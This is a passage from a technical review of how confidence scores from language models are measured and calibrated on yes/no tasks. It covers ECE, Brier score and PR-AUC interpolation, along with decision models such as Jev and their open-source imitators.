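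But this total splits differently. As Plaud and colleagues explain, the expected value of a proper score is the sum of a calibration error and a remainder called refinement. If cases are grouped by reported probability p, and f is the observed frequency in a group, the Brier score's calibration error is the average of (f − p)² and its refinement is the average of f(1 − f). The refinement is the score that would remain if every p were replaced by its group's f.

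| Number scored | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| s | 0.0225 | 0.1375 | 0.16 |

Grouping by c puts all 1,000 cases in one group, with f = 0.8 and a refinement of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Grouping by s makes two groups, with refinements of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, for an average of 0.1375. In both groups s differs from f by 0.15, so the squared difference is 0.0225.

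The score of c already included the 0.0225 that appears as calibration error in s. It was counted there as refinement, because someone needs to see the answer, not just "0.8", to separate the reliable answers from the unreliable ones. Changing s from 0.8 to 0.95 and from 0.2 to 0.35 would lower the Brier score to 0.1375, but finding those two frequencies requires labelled cases.

At any one confidence level, w(1 − w)(A_yes − A_no)² moves from refinement to calibration error. In the example, this is 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.0225. Unlike the difference in ECE, this amount is positive whenever yes and no answers differ in accuracy, even if the model is overconfident in both.

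Log loss behaves in the same way, because the probability given to what actually happened is c if the answer is right and 1 − c if it is wrong, whether one scores the answer confidence or the class probability. In the example, the log loss is 0.50 in both cases. For answers, it is the sum of a calibration error of 0 and a refinement of 0.50. For classes, the calibration error is about 0.08 and the refinement about 0.42.

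For a yes/no task, a Brier score or log loss therefore evaluates both the class probability and the answer confidence, but an ECE evaluates only one of them, so a paper that reports an ECE has to specify which.

### Does mixing up the two numbers explain poor calibration?

These results show how large an error can come from scoring c as if it were s, a confusion that Sun and colleagues blame for some reports of unreliable confidence. Suppose a model screens 1,000 abstracts with c = 0.95 every time. It accepts 100, of which 95 are relevant, and rejects 900, of which 45 are relevant, so 140 are relevant in all. Anyone who treats 0.95 as the probability of relevance will compare it with the 14% of abstracts that are relevant and calculate an ECE of 0.81. After conversion, s is 0.95 for the accepted abstracts and 0.05 for the rejected ones. Both values match the actual proportions of relevant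 abstracts, so the ECE is 0.

The ECE doesn't always reveal the mistake, however. In the first example, reading c as s means comparing 0.8 with the overall share of positive cases, 0.65, which gives an ECE of 0.15, the same as after a correct conversion. The Brier score does change, from 0.25 before conversion to 0.16 after it.

The class ECE can't be below the answer ECE, so converting c to a class probability leaves the calibration error the same or makes it larger. Studies that compared c with whether the answer was right can therefore understate the calibration error of the class probability, but can't overstate it. Sun and colleagues accept that this comparison suits questions about the answer, but say it overstates unreliability when a task needs a class probability. For calibration, that is wrong. One of the two papers they cite here, by Tian and colleagues, used open-ended questions,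 which have no positive class, so there was nothing to convert.

Their argument is stronger for ranking. The model with 1,000 cases gives every answer the same confidence, so c can't separate right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.5). Yet s separates positive from negative cases fairly well (AUROC 0.83), because the answers are usually right. If a study found c useless for spotting errors, the class score could easily have been good in the same data.

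### How far "yes" and "no" differ in practice

Few studies of language models report calibration separately for each answer, but several report enough to work out how often each answer was right. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models single slices from brain MRI scans. They asked the models whether each slice showed a tumour or gross abnormality, and how confident they were from 0 to 100. Of the 1,206 slices from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, 70% were positive. The accuracies below are calculated from the error rates in the paper, and the confidence ranges cover both these patients and a group of healthy volunteers.

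| Model | "Yes" right | "No" right | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 83% | 44% | 0.92–0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80% | 46% | 0.95–0.96 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 77% | 41% | 0.80–0.81 |
| MedGemma-4B | 84% | 38% | 0.95 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 72% | 32% | 0.88–0.90 |

All eight models were right more often when they answered "yes" than when they answered "no". If GLM-4.6V-Flash's confidence was similar for both answers, it was nearly calibrated on its "yes" answers and about 40 points too confident on its "no" answers.

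MedGemma-4B is close to the constant-confidence example, since its confidence averaged 0.95 on every group of slices. If we treat its confidence as exactly 0.95 throughout, its answer ECE is 0.41, because 54% of its answers were right. Its class ECE is also 0.41, because both answers were overconfident and their errors did not cancel. But the ECE does not show that the error is much larger for "no" than for "yes". The slices were positive 84% of the time when the model answered "yes" (s = 0.95), a gap of 0.11, and 62% of the time when it answered "no" (s = 0.05), a gap of 0.57. A clinician who relied on "no, 95%" would be wrong more often than right.

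Some of these errors may come from the labels. The labels were based on outlines drawn using several types of scan, so an abnormality could be invisible on the one slice a model saw. They also included changes caused by treatment. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues retested four models using only positive slices with large abnormalities and negative slices well away from any abnormality. With the same share of positive slices as in the original test, Gemma-4-12B's "no" would still have been right only about 48% of the time.

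### The less reliable answer depends on the base rate

The same models were also given 2,682 slices from healthy volunteers, for which the correct answer is always "no". Gemma-4-12B answered "yes" for 47.5% of them. Its mean confidence s over both groups of people was about 0.97 for "yes" and 0.905 for "no". On the healthy volunteers' slices, its "yes" answers were therefore all wrong despite an s of about 0.97, while its "no" answers were slightly underconfident.

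Those scans came from different machines and still showed the skull, so the change isn't due to the base rate alone. To isolate the base rate, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues kept each model's error rates on the patients fixed and recalculated its accuracy for other shares of positive slices. If 10% of slices were positive instead of 70%, Gemma-4-12B's "yes" would be right 19% of the time instead of 83%, and its "no" would be right 94% of the time instead of 44%. The more reliable answer would switch from "yes" to "no" even though the model's error rates on positive and negative slices stayed the same.

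This also affects whether confidence seems to predict correctness. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues split the covariance between the two into a part that comes from differences between the answers and a part from differences within each answer. The part between answers is

u(1 − u) · (m_yes − m_no) · (A_yes − A_no)

where u is the share of "yes" answers, m_yes and m_no are the mean confidences, and A_yes and A_no are now the accuracies over all confidence levels. For Gemma-4-12B there was hardly anything within answers. Its mean confidence was 0.969 for a right "yes" and 0.970 for a wrong one, and 0.905 for "no" either way. It was always more confident in "yes", so its confidence went with correctness where "yes" was the more reliable answer and against it where "no" was. The correlation on the healthy volunteers was −0.82. For all eight models, it had opposite signs in the two groups, though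 for some it was near zero.

When positive cases are very rare, even a confident "yes" can be very unlikely to be correct. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open models whether the first variable directly causes the second, for each ordered pair of variables in six published causal diagrams. Most pairs have no direct link. On the largest diagram, with 186 variables, only 1.8% of the "yes" answers were right. Across all six, the models gave about 712,000 false "yes" answers, nearly 80% of them with a stated confidence of at least 80. Those confident answers convert to s of 0.8 or more for pairs with no link in the reference diagram.

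Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that some of those links may be real but missing from the diagrams. Even so, stated confidence predicted correctness worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.36 for the smaller models and 0.45 for the larger ones. A likely reason is that, as in the MRI study, the models were more confident when they answered "yes", which was usually wrong.

### Phishing and safety classifiers

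In a study of phishing emails, "no" was a more reliable answer than "yes" even though the classes were balanced. *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, the model built to return probabilities, on 1,500 emails, of which 740 were phishing. Jev's precision and recall imply that it labelled 1,015 emails "phishing", about 71% of them correctly, and 485 "legitimate", about 97% of them correctly. Its overall accuracy was 79.7%.

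Malik and colleagues set out to measure how well confidence matches correctness, but they applied the conversion rule and then compared s with the share of phishing emails. Jev's ECE of 0.159 is therefore a class ECE. If c stayed above 0.5, its answer ECE in matching bins was at most 0.159. The Brier score of 0.170 applies to both class probability and answer confidence.

These figures allow a useful comparison. Suppose a system gave the same 1,500 answers as Jev but always stated a confidence of 0.797, its overall accuracy. Its answer ECE would be 0, and its class ECE would be 0.11, entirely because of the difference between 71% and 97%. Its Brier score would be 0.162, slightly better than Jev's. On this dataset, then, Jev's individual confidences were worth no more than one well-chosen constant, and yet Jev had the lowest ECE and Brier score of the four systems. (The constant has an unfair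 advantage, because one has to know the right answers to choose it.)

Safety classifiers, which decide whether to flag a text as harmful, don't share a common direction. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested a range of models on about 1,400 texts from seven datasets, half of them harmful. The reported rates of false alarms and misses imply these accuracies:

| Model | "Flag" right | "Do not flag" right |
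|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 69% | 85% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 89% | 82% |

OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest ECEs among the general-purpose models (0.127, from token probabilities), with an accuracy of 68%. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.80. If that average was also similar for both answers, "flag" was close to calibrated and "do not flag" was too confident by about 17 percentage points. We can't check this because Hu doesn't report confidence by answer. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), an earlier study of models built for moderation, also pools errors across both answers. Its best average ECE was 14.4% for classifying users' prompts and 11.4% for models' responses.

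Hu reports a "class-conditional" ECE, but it splits the texts by their true class instead of by the model's answer. For Llama-3.1-8B it is 0.03 on harmful texts and 0.73 on harmless ones. These figures don't by themselves show poor class calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier can have very uneven ones. Suppose a classifier gives 100 texts s = 0.8, and 80 of them are harmful. It flags all 100 with c = 0.8. It is right on all 80 harmful texts, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.2 there, and wrong on all 20 harmless texts, where the gap is 0.8. Llama-3.1-8B's 0.73 is mostly due to its flagging 85% of the harmless texts. The true class is unknown when the model flags a text, so measuring how far to trust a flag requires grouping the texts by the model's answer.

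## Ranking cases and setting thresholds with single-pass scores

Sorting abstracts by class probability s is meant to put positives above negatives, while sorting them by prediction confidence q is meant to put correct answers above incorrect ones. A model can do one of these well and the other no better than chance.

Suppose a model is right on 90% of relevant abstracts and on 90% of irrelevant ones, and always states a confidence of 0.9. After conversion, s is 0.9 for every "yes" and 0.1 for every "no". If we draw one relevant and one irrelevant abstract at random, the relevant one has the higher s with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the two tie with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Ties count as half, so the AUROC for class is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. The AUROC for correctness is 0.5, because every right answer has the same confidence as every wrong one.

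If a score has one value for "yes" and a lower one for "no", its class AUROC is the average of the model's accuracies on the two classes. A high class AUROC may therefore mean only that the model answers well. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that got every question right, so its AUROC for correctness was undefined because there were no wrong answers to rank below the right ones. On a yes/no task, such a model would have a class AUROC of 1 as long as its confidence stayed above 0.5.

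*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) measured both kinds of ranking. The models read some word pairs and completed others. They later had to classify the second word of each pair as coming from the user or from themselves, and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. When Llama 3.3 70B received feedback after each reply, its answers separated the two sources better (d′, a measure on which 0 is chance, rose from 2.01 to 2.28), but its AUROC for correctness fell to 0.34, worse than chance. This was mostly because its confidence differed between the two sources. For words from the user, confidence tracked correctness more closely with feedback than without.

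High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 was right on 85.3% of all questions but on only 11.3% of the 10% it was most confident about. Accepting its most confident answers would have been much worse than accepting answers at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, was right on 92.7% of all questions and on 98.7% of the 30% it was most confident about.

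### How many thresholds a score offers

Even a score that ranks answers well may be hard to use for selective prediction. A program that accepts answers with q above a threshold and sends the rest to a person must treat all cases with the same q alike. If 58% of the cases share one value of q, raising the threshold past that value sends all of them to a person, and no threshold can send only some of them.

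Sun and colleagues call this the score granularity gap. They measured it for nine models on 1,000 questions from BoolQ, 1,000 items from MNLI and 890 yes/no questions from PubMedQA. The models included GPT-4o mini, GPT-5-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, all well behind today's best. Two models often produced unreadable replies on BoolQ, so 25 of the 27 model–dataset pairs remained. For each pair, Sun and colleagues compared seven scores on the 30% of cases they had set aside for testing:

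| Score | Calls per case |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence, converted to s | 1 |
| Average over ten sub-questions | 10 |
| Average over ten paraphrases of the prompt | 10 |
| Ten sub-questions, combined by logistic regression | 10 |
| The same combination after temperature scaling | 10 |
| Ten paraphrases, combined by logistic regression | 10 |
| Best three sub-questions, found by trying every set of three | 3 |

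Each sub-question was written by hand for its dataset and covered one aspect of the decision, such as whether two sentences share many words. The logistic regression learned from labelled examples how much weight to give each reply. Sun and colleagues included the score from the best three sub-questions only to see how much information a few questions could provide, and don't recommend using it in practice.

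They counted acceptance levels, meaning the distinct values of q after rounding to four decimals. Because a few stray values can inflate this count, they also measured how evenly the cases were spread. They divided the range from 0.5 to 1 into 20 bins and computed the entropy, which is 0 if all cases fall in one bin and about 3.0 if the bins are equally full.

For ranking by class, they used PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of the cases above a threshold that are positive, and recall is the share of all positive cases that are above it. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. A random score has a PR-AUC of about π, the base rate, which was between 62% and 66% in these datasets. To make chance 0 and perfection 1, Sun and colleagues normalised the result:

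normalised PR-AUC = (PR-AUC − π) / (1 − π)

The converted stated confidence had a mean normalised PR-AUC of 0.80, ranging from 0.41 to 0.95. But it offered a median of only 6 acceptance levels, and never more than 13. In the median pair, 58% of cases were at the most common level, and the entropy was 1.1. GPT-4o mini on MNLI gave four values of s, which converted to only two values of q. Sun and colleagues conclude that stated confidence ranks cases surprisingly well but is too coarse for setting thresholds.

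### Getting more levels

Token probabilities gave more levels without extra calls. They were available only for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini, where they gave 24 to 91 levels and raised the PR-AUC by 0.003 to 0.050. However, 65% to 94% of cases had q above 0.99, where rounding made many values identical.

Temperature scaling spreads such values out without changing their order. With GPT-4o mini, a program allowing at most 5% errors could accept 0–5% of cases before scaling and 63–75% after. This improvement depends on the test allowing only thresholds about 0.005 apart. Someone who can set a threshold at 0.9987 would gain nothing from scaling, because thresholds can select the same groups of cases before and after.

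Song and Lee (2026), in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, found a much larger benefit from token probabilities because their baseline was the written answer alone. They asked four models that accept images whether photos or video clips showed something abnormal. With yes/no answers on surveillance videos, the average AUROC was 0.722 for the answer and 0.853 for the probability of "yes". The probabilities also ranked inputs that had received the same answer. Among inputs a model answered with "no", the AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.89, depending on the model and dataset.

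Combining ten queries gave the most levels. When Sun and colleagues used the sub-questions with logistic regression and temperature scaling, the median number of levels rose from 6 to 228, the share of cases at the most common level fell from 58% to 3%, and the entropy rose from 1.1 to 2.4. However, ranking rarely improved. The combined sub-questions had a higher PR-AUC than the single stated confidence in 4 of the 25 pairs, and the combined paraphrases did in 9.

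Most of the gains were in weaker models. Paraphrases raised the PR-AUC of Llama 3.1 8B on MNLI from 0.799 to 0.952, while sub-questions lowered that of GPT-4.1 mini on PubMedQA from 0.953 to 0.667. Fitted weights were necessary on MNLI because high scores on some sub-questions indicated the negative class. Averaging the sub-question scores there gave a PR-AUC of 0.462, compared with 0.912 for logistic regression.

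More levels are useful only if they separate cases that really differ. When Sun and colleagues added random noise to the stated confidences, the number of cases a program could accept stayed the same in 17 of the 18 pairs they tried. When Song and Lee ran one model at higher numerical precision, the number of distinct scores on the surveillance videos rose from 137 to 65,885, but the AUROC rose only from 0.8526 to 0.8527.

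Asking for more digits doesn't help either. When Sun and colleagues requested confidences with three decimals, the PR-AUC fell in all six pairs. GPT-4o mini's PR-AUC on PubMedQA dropped from 0.936 to 0.580, which is below the base rate and therefore worse than a random ranking.

Newer models also use few of the possible numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on exam, mathematics and trick questions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 numbers, and its three most common made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

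Dai and Wang then tried other scales. For every model, confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, after accounting for the model's accuracy. The improvement was small for GPT-5.2 (0.95 against 0.92, where 1 means the confidence uses all the information behind the answers). A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and did worse. When a model returns only text, 0 to 20 seems a sensible scale to try, though this experiment did not test it on yes/no classification.

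### Does stated confidence really rank well?

GPT-5-nano's results cast doubt on the claim that stated confidence ranks well. On all three datasets, it had a single acceptance level, so its confidence never varied. Its accuracies were also within the range of the base rates, which suggests that it chose the positive class every time. A score like that contains no information about which cases are positive, yet its PR-AUC was above 0.8:

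| Dataset | GPT-5-nano's accuracy | Reported PR-AUC | (1 + accuracy) / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.623 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| MNLI | 0.660 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| PubMedQA | 0.622 | 0.811 | 0.811 |

The last column gives the area under a precision–recall curve drawn with a straight line between its points. With a constant score, any threshold that selects a case selects every case, so recall is 1 and precision is π. Software often adds a second point with recall 0 and precision 1, as scikit-learn's *precision_recall_curve* does to make the graph start at the vertical axis. The area under a straight line between these two points is (1 + π)/2.

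A stepwise calculation, usually called average precision, avoids this. It multiplies the precision at each threshold by the recall gained there and adds up the results. For a constant score, the result is 1 × π = π, the same as chance. According to scikit-learn's documentation for *average_precision_score*, the straight-line version "can be too optimistic".

If GPT-5-nano's accuracies equal the base rates, the match in all three rows to three decimals is strong evidence that Sun and colleagues used straight lines. This is an inference from their table, but it has large consequences for the normalised scores. A constant score then gets ((1 + π)/2 − π)/(1 − π) = 0.5, not 0. Two of the other pairs, Llama 3.1 8B on MNLI and Gemini 2.5 Flash on PubMedQA, scored about 0.41, less than a constant. (They may still rank better than chance, since the straight line adds less area when a score has more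 levels.)

The mean of 0.80 therefore doesn't measure where stated confidence falls between chance and perfection. With the three accuracies as base rates, the table's values average 0.77. Setting only GPT-5-nano's rows to 0, their correct value, lowers the mean to 0.71. The true mean is probably lower still, but calculating it would require the individual scores.

The stated confidences of Sun and colleagues' models rank cases well by class, but mostly because the models' answers are accurate. If 62% of cases are positive, the model that is 90% accurate on each class and always states 0.9 has a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.558/(0.558 + 0.038) = 0.936 for its "yes" answers. Its straight-line PR-AUC is 0.949 and its stepwise PR-AUC is 0.905, or 0.87 and 0.75 after normalising. Eight of Sun and colleagues' pairs had an accuracy between 89% and 91%, and their PR-AUCs were between 0.926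 and 0.983, a range that includes the straight-line value for this model, even though its confidence never varies.

The straight lines also favour stated confidence over the ten-query scores. A score with six levels can gain a lot of area from them, but with hundreds of levels each line is short and adds almost none. Some of the pairs in which combining queries seemed to worsen the ranking might therefore show no loss with average precision. The largest losses, such as GPT-4.1 mini's fall from 0.953 to 0.667, are too big for the straight lines to explain. Asking for three decimals also does some real harm, since 0.580 is below chance by either method.

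Song and Lee show such a reversal on XD-Violence, a set of videos with violent scenes. When they scored Qwen3-VL-8B by its written answers, no threshold reached a precision above 52.2%, but the area under the precision-recall curve was 74.1% with straight lines between the points. With steps, which give average precision, the same scores got 50.7%. The model's token probabilities got 70.6% with straight lines and 70.3% with steps. The written answers therefore beat the token probabilities with straight lines but lost by almost 20 points with steps.

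The problem is older than language models. In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) gave ten software tools the output of one classifier that sorted cells into two groups. The tools returned six different AUPRC values, from 0.416 to 0.684. Most of the tools agreed on AUROC, where joining two points with a straight line gives the same area as counting ties as half. But AUROC can also be wrong if a program processes tied cases one at a time. On the surveillance videos, Song and Lee found that reordering tied frames could change the AUROC of the written answers by 31 percentage points on average.

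### Interpolation when a program rejects answers

The choice between lines and steps also affects the evaluation of selective prediction. An accuracy–rejection curve plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the fraction rejected, starting with the least confident, and AUARC is the area under it. By convention, accuracy is 1 when no answers remain. A model that assigns the same confidence to every answer and has accuracy a therefore gets an AUARC of (1 + a)/2 with a straight line but only a with steps.

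Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five kinds of confidence for Qwen3-32B. They averaged the results over the SST-2 film reviews, which have two labels, and three datasets with four to ten labels:

| Confidence | AUARC, straight lines (rank) | AUARC, steps (rank) | Share of cases on the five commonest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four sampled answers | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) | 100% |
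| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) | 92% |
| Stated confidence in the better of two guesses | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) | 93% |
| Average of four sampled stated confidences | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) | 45% |
| Label-token probability | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) | 0% |

Agreement among four samples fell from best to worst. With two labels, this agreement can take only three values, because two, three or four of the answers agree. Random confidences had a stepwise AUARC of 0.652, so agreement was only slightly better than rejecting answers at random. The label-token probabilities had so many distinct values that the choice of method made no difference.

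Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend steps, which are clearly better for scores with few values. Over the most confident group, the straight line rises to 1, even though rejecting answers at random from that group doesn't make the rest more accurate. When the group is large, this adds a lot of area that no program can use. Steps are slightly strict, since a program could reject a random part of a tied group and reach an accuracy between two steps.

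With only eight distinct stated confidences on SST-2, a small gain in accuracy can require rejecting many more sentences. Rejecting 23.6% of the sentences gives an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest, but reaching 98% requires the next threshold, which rejects 39.7%.

### Weighting the digits of a stated confidence

To get more values from the same reply, Merdjanovska and colleagues use the probabilities of the digits. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits in each position. Instead of taking 95 at face value, they compute an average over the alternatives:

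confidence in % = Σ 10d · P(tens digit = d) + Σ d · P(units digit = d)

Both sums run over the digits d from 0 to 9. Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and that after writing 9 the model gives the units digit probability 0.8 of being 5 and 0.2 of being 8. The tens contribute 63 + 24 = 87 and the units contribute 4 + 1.6 = 5.6, so the confidence is 92.6% instead of the 95% given by the most likely digits.

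The formula is an approximation because the probabilities of the units digit depend on the tens digit, and an interface returns them only for the tens digit that the model wrote, here 9. If the model would always have followed an 8 with a 5, the exact average would be 0.7 × 95.6 + 0.3 × 85 = 92.4%. The error is usually small, since it is at most 9 points multiplied by the total probability of the other tens digits. The formula also assumes that every digit is its own token and that the number has two digits, so a reply of "100" needs separate treatment.

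Digit weighting produced 630 distinct values on SST-2 and up to 2,227 on the other datasets. It raised the average stepwise AUARC from 0.713 to 0.736, about as well as averaging four sampled confidences (0.734). It needs one call and no more compute than asking for a stated confidence in the ordinary way, while the four samples need four times as much. On SST-2, it reduced the share of sentences that had to be rejected to reach 98% accuracy from 39.7% to 28.1%.

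Most of this gain seems to come from having more thresholds. The AUROC for correctness, which already gives ties half credit, rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and the ECE barely changed (0.235 to 0.234). Digit weighting therefore makes a stated confidence easier to use but hardly more accurate. The result is still a confidence in the chosen answer, so it has to be converted for a yes/no task that needs a class probability.

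The method also requires an interface that returns token probabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interface did not return them, and 96% of the model's stated confidences fell on its five most common values. Merdjanovska and colleagues could get finer values from this model only by sampling. Averaging four stated confidences lowered the share on the five most common values to 42% and raised the stepwise AUARC from 0.771 to 0.790, at about four times the cost.

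## Models built to return class probabilities

A decision model takes a case and a question with a fixed list of answers, and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. The best known is Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, describes it as a function that ordinary software can call, with unstructured text going in and decisions with probabilities coming out. (Diogo Almeida founded TypeSafe after working at OpenAI on the research behind ChatGPT.)

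### What Jev returns

TypeSafe's *Introduction* to Jev lists three types of question:

- Noul asks whether a statement is true and returns one number from 0 to 1, the probability of "yes".
- Choice asks for one option from a list and returns the chosen option, a probability for every option and a value called "confidence".
- Score asks where a case falls on a scale of worded levels and returns a score, a probability for every level and a "confidence".

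In a screening task, the Noul question "Is this abstract relevant?" returns the class probability s, so no conversion is needed. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) shows a recorded example in which Jev judged whether a customer was asking for a refund. The page displays the result both as "no" with 0.93 and as a 0.07 probability of "yes".

The "confidence" of a Choice answer differs from the answer confidence c. In an example from TypeSafe's documentation, reproduced in the unofficial Japanese guide *Jev 図解ガイド*, Jev sends a support message to the technical team. That option has a probability of 0.840, but the confidence is 0.596. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, found a correlation of 0.9997 between this confidence and the probability of the chosen option, so it adds almost no information. Using it in the conversion rule would distort s. If "not relevant" had a probability of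 0.84 and a confidence of 0.60, s would be 0.16, but converting the confidence would give 0.40.

TypeSafe says that Jev evaluates every question in a request separately, and recommends splitting a complex judgment into simple questions whose answers the user's code combines. For a review with three inclusion criteria, the questions might cover the patients, the treatment and the study design. If Jev returns 0.8 for each criterion, and those answers are calibrated, the probability that an abstract meets all three is 0.8 when the criteria always hold or fail together, 0.51 when they are independent, and 0.4 when no two ever fail together. Code that multiplies the three numbers returns 0.51 in every case, so three calibrated answers can combine into a miscalibrated class probability.

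### The calibration claim

According to Almeida, TypeSafe trained Jev with a method it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions (RLCD), which the company says optimises for "epistemically honest probabilities". As Denney and DiGiuseppe note, TypeSafe has not published the training data, the reward or the model's architecture, so outsiders can only test what Jev returns.

Almeida also explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which is a weaker property than calibration. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) had Jev choose among 77 intents for messages from Banking77, a public dataset of questions to a bank. Answers with a probability of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, and answers with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 44% of the time. Higher confidence did mean higher accuracy, but the less certain answers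 were overconfident by about 20 percentage points. In Huxiu's interview *对话Jev创始人* (2026), Almeida acknowledged that Jev's calibration still has clear room for improvement.

Molas (2026) argues in *Jev can't be calibrated* that no training, however good, can make Jev calibrated for every user, because calibration depends on the population as well as the model. Jev may be calibrated for one company's emails but not for another's.

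This argument would not apply to a model that gave the exact chance of spam for every text, if that chance were the same at both companies. Real models give the same score to texts with different chances of being spam. Suppose Jev gives a score of 0.7 to two kinds of email, one 90% spam and the other 50%. A company that receives equal numbers of both finds that 70% of these emails are spam, as predicted. A company that receives four of the second kind for each of the first finds that 58% are spam. TypeSafe's claim could therefore be true for its own data but false for a user's.

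### Turning an ordinary model into a decision model

Developers quickly built open versions. Li and Wagle count more than 60 in *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) on the leaderboard of JevBench, a benchmark for decision models with 231 public questions. Many of them list the options in a prompt to an ordinary, unmodified language model and read the label-token probabilities.

Li and Wagle number the options instead of lettering them, since tasks like Banking77 have more options than there are letters. They start the model's reply with "Best answer: [" and compute the probability that it continues with "1]", "2]" and so on. Without the closing bracket, the probability of "1" would include that of "12". For each option, they multiply the probabilities of its tokens, then divide by the total over all options.

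They tested this on two Qwen models, before and after fine-tuning on public datasets labelled by people. The fine-tuning either changed all the weights or used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. Both versions penalised changes in the model's other behaviour.

| Model | JevBench accuracy | JevBench ECE | Banking77 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, unmodified | 81.4% | 0.057 | 69.0% |
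| Qwen3.5-4B, all weights trained | 80.1% | 0.070 | 75.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, LoRA | 84.0% | 0.050 | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, unmodified | 56.7% | 0.278 | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, all weights trained | 58.0% | 0.118 | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, LoRA | 61.0% | 0.121 | 59.0% |

The ECE is presumably for the top answer, since the questions have different numbers of options. For the larger model, the best fine-tuned version got only six more of the 231 questions right than the unmodified one. Training helped more on Banking77, whose intents resemble part of the training data, and it more than halved the small model's calibration error. When Li and Wagle trained the larger model only on recognising intents, however, its JevBench accuracy fell by 6.5 points and its ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.134.

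Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) compared larger models with Jev itself in *Releasing the Inner Jev*. They wrote a 2,352-question test, OpenDecisions, and scored each model by the average of its accuracy (corrected for guessing) and its calibration, both on a scale where 100 is perfect. The calibration part measures class calibration for yes/no questions and mostly answer calibration for the rest. Jev scored 80.1, and Gemma 4 31B scored 79.6 with temperature scaling but no fine-tuning.

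Geuter and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma with LoRA on 261,561 questions. Most came from public datasets, and language models or code generated the others. For the public data, the training target was the average of the dataset's label and the probabilities from a teacher model, Qwen3.8-27B, which reasoned before answering. Some datasets recorded how people had voted instead of a single label, so if 60% voted "yes" and the teacher gave "yes" a probability of 0.9, the target was 0.75. The training minimised cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model's probability equals the target, so the model learns to return probabilities between 0 and 1 without reinforcement learning.

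The fine-tuned Gemma scored 89.0, 8.9 points more than Jev. That gap probably overstates its advantage on other tasks, because about a quarter of the test questions came from code that also produced 28,442 of the training questions. The teacher was also one of three models that checked the answers to the other test questions. On public decision datasets, the fine-tuned models were only about as accurate and well calibrated as Jev.

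The released version is unsuitable for ranking abstracts because its serving code moves every probability of "yes" between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer. It probably does this because JevBench's scoring treats values in that range as abstentions. Abstracts with s = 0.21 and s = 0.49 therefore both get 0.199. If 60 of 100 abstracts with s = 0.6 are relevant, the model was calibrated on them, but the served value of 0.801 is about 0.2 too high. The code is public, so anyone who needs class probabilities can remove this step.

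The *AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses no fine-tuning. It averages log-probabilities over different orders of the options and can also correct for label priors. On a yes/no task, detecting attempts to hijack a model with planted instructions, the two corrections together raised average accuracy over eight models from 72.0% to 76.2%. Without these corrections, reversing the options changed 18% of the answers. Averaging reduced this to zero, which is guaranteed with two options because the average always includes both orders.

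The corrections helped less with answer calibration, lowering the average error from 0.202 to 0.170 on that task but raising it from 0.276 to 0.285 on a task with 20 news topics. Temperature scaling on 100 to 500 labelled examples reduced these errors to 0.095 and 0.099. So an unmodified model can make decisions about as well as one trained for the purpose, but may still need labelled data to produce trustworthy probabilities.

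### Seven political science studies

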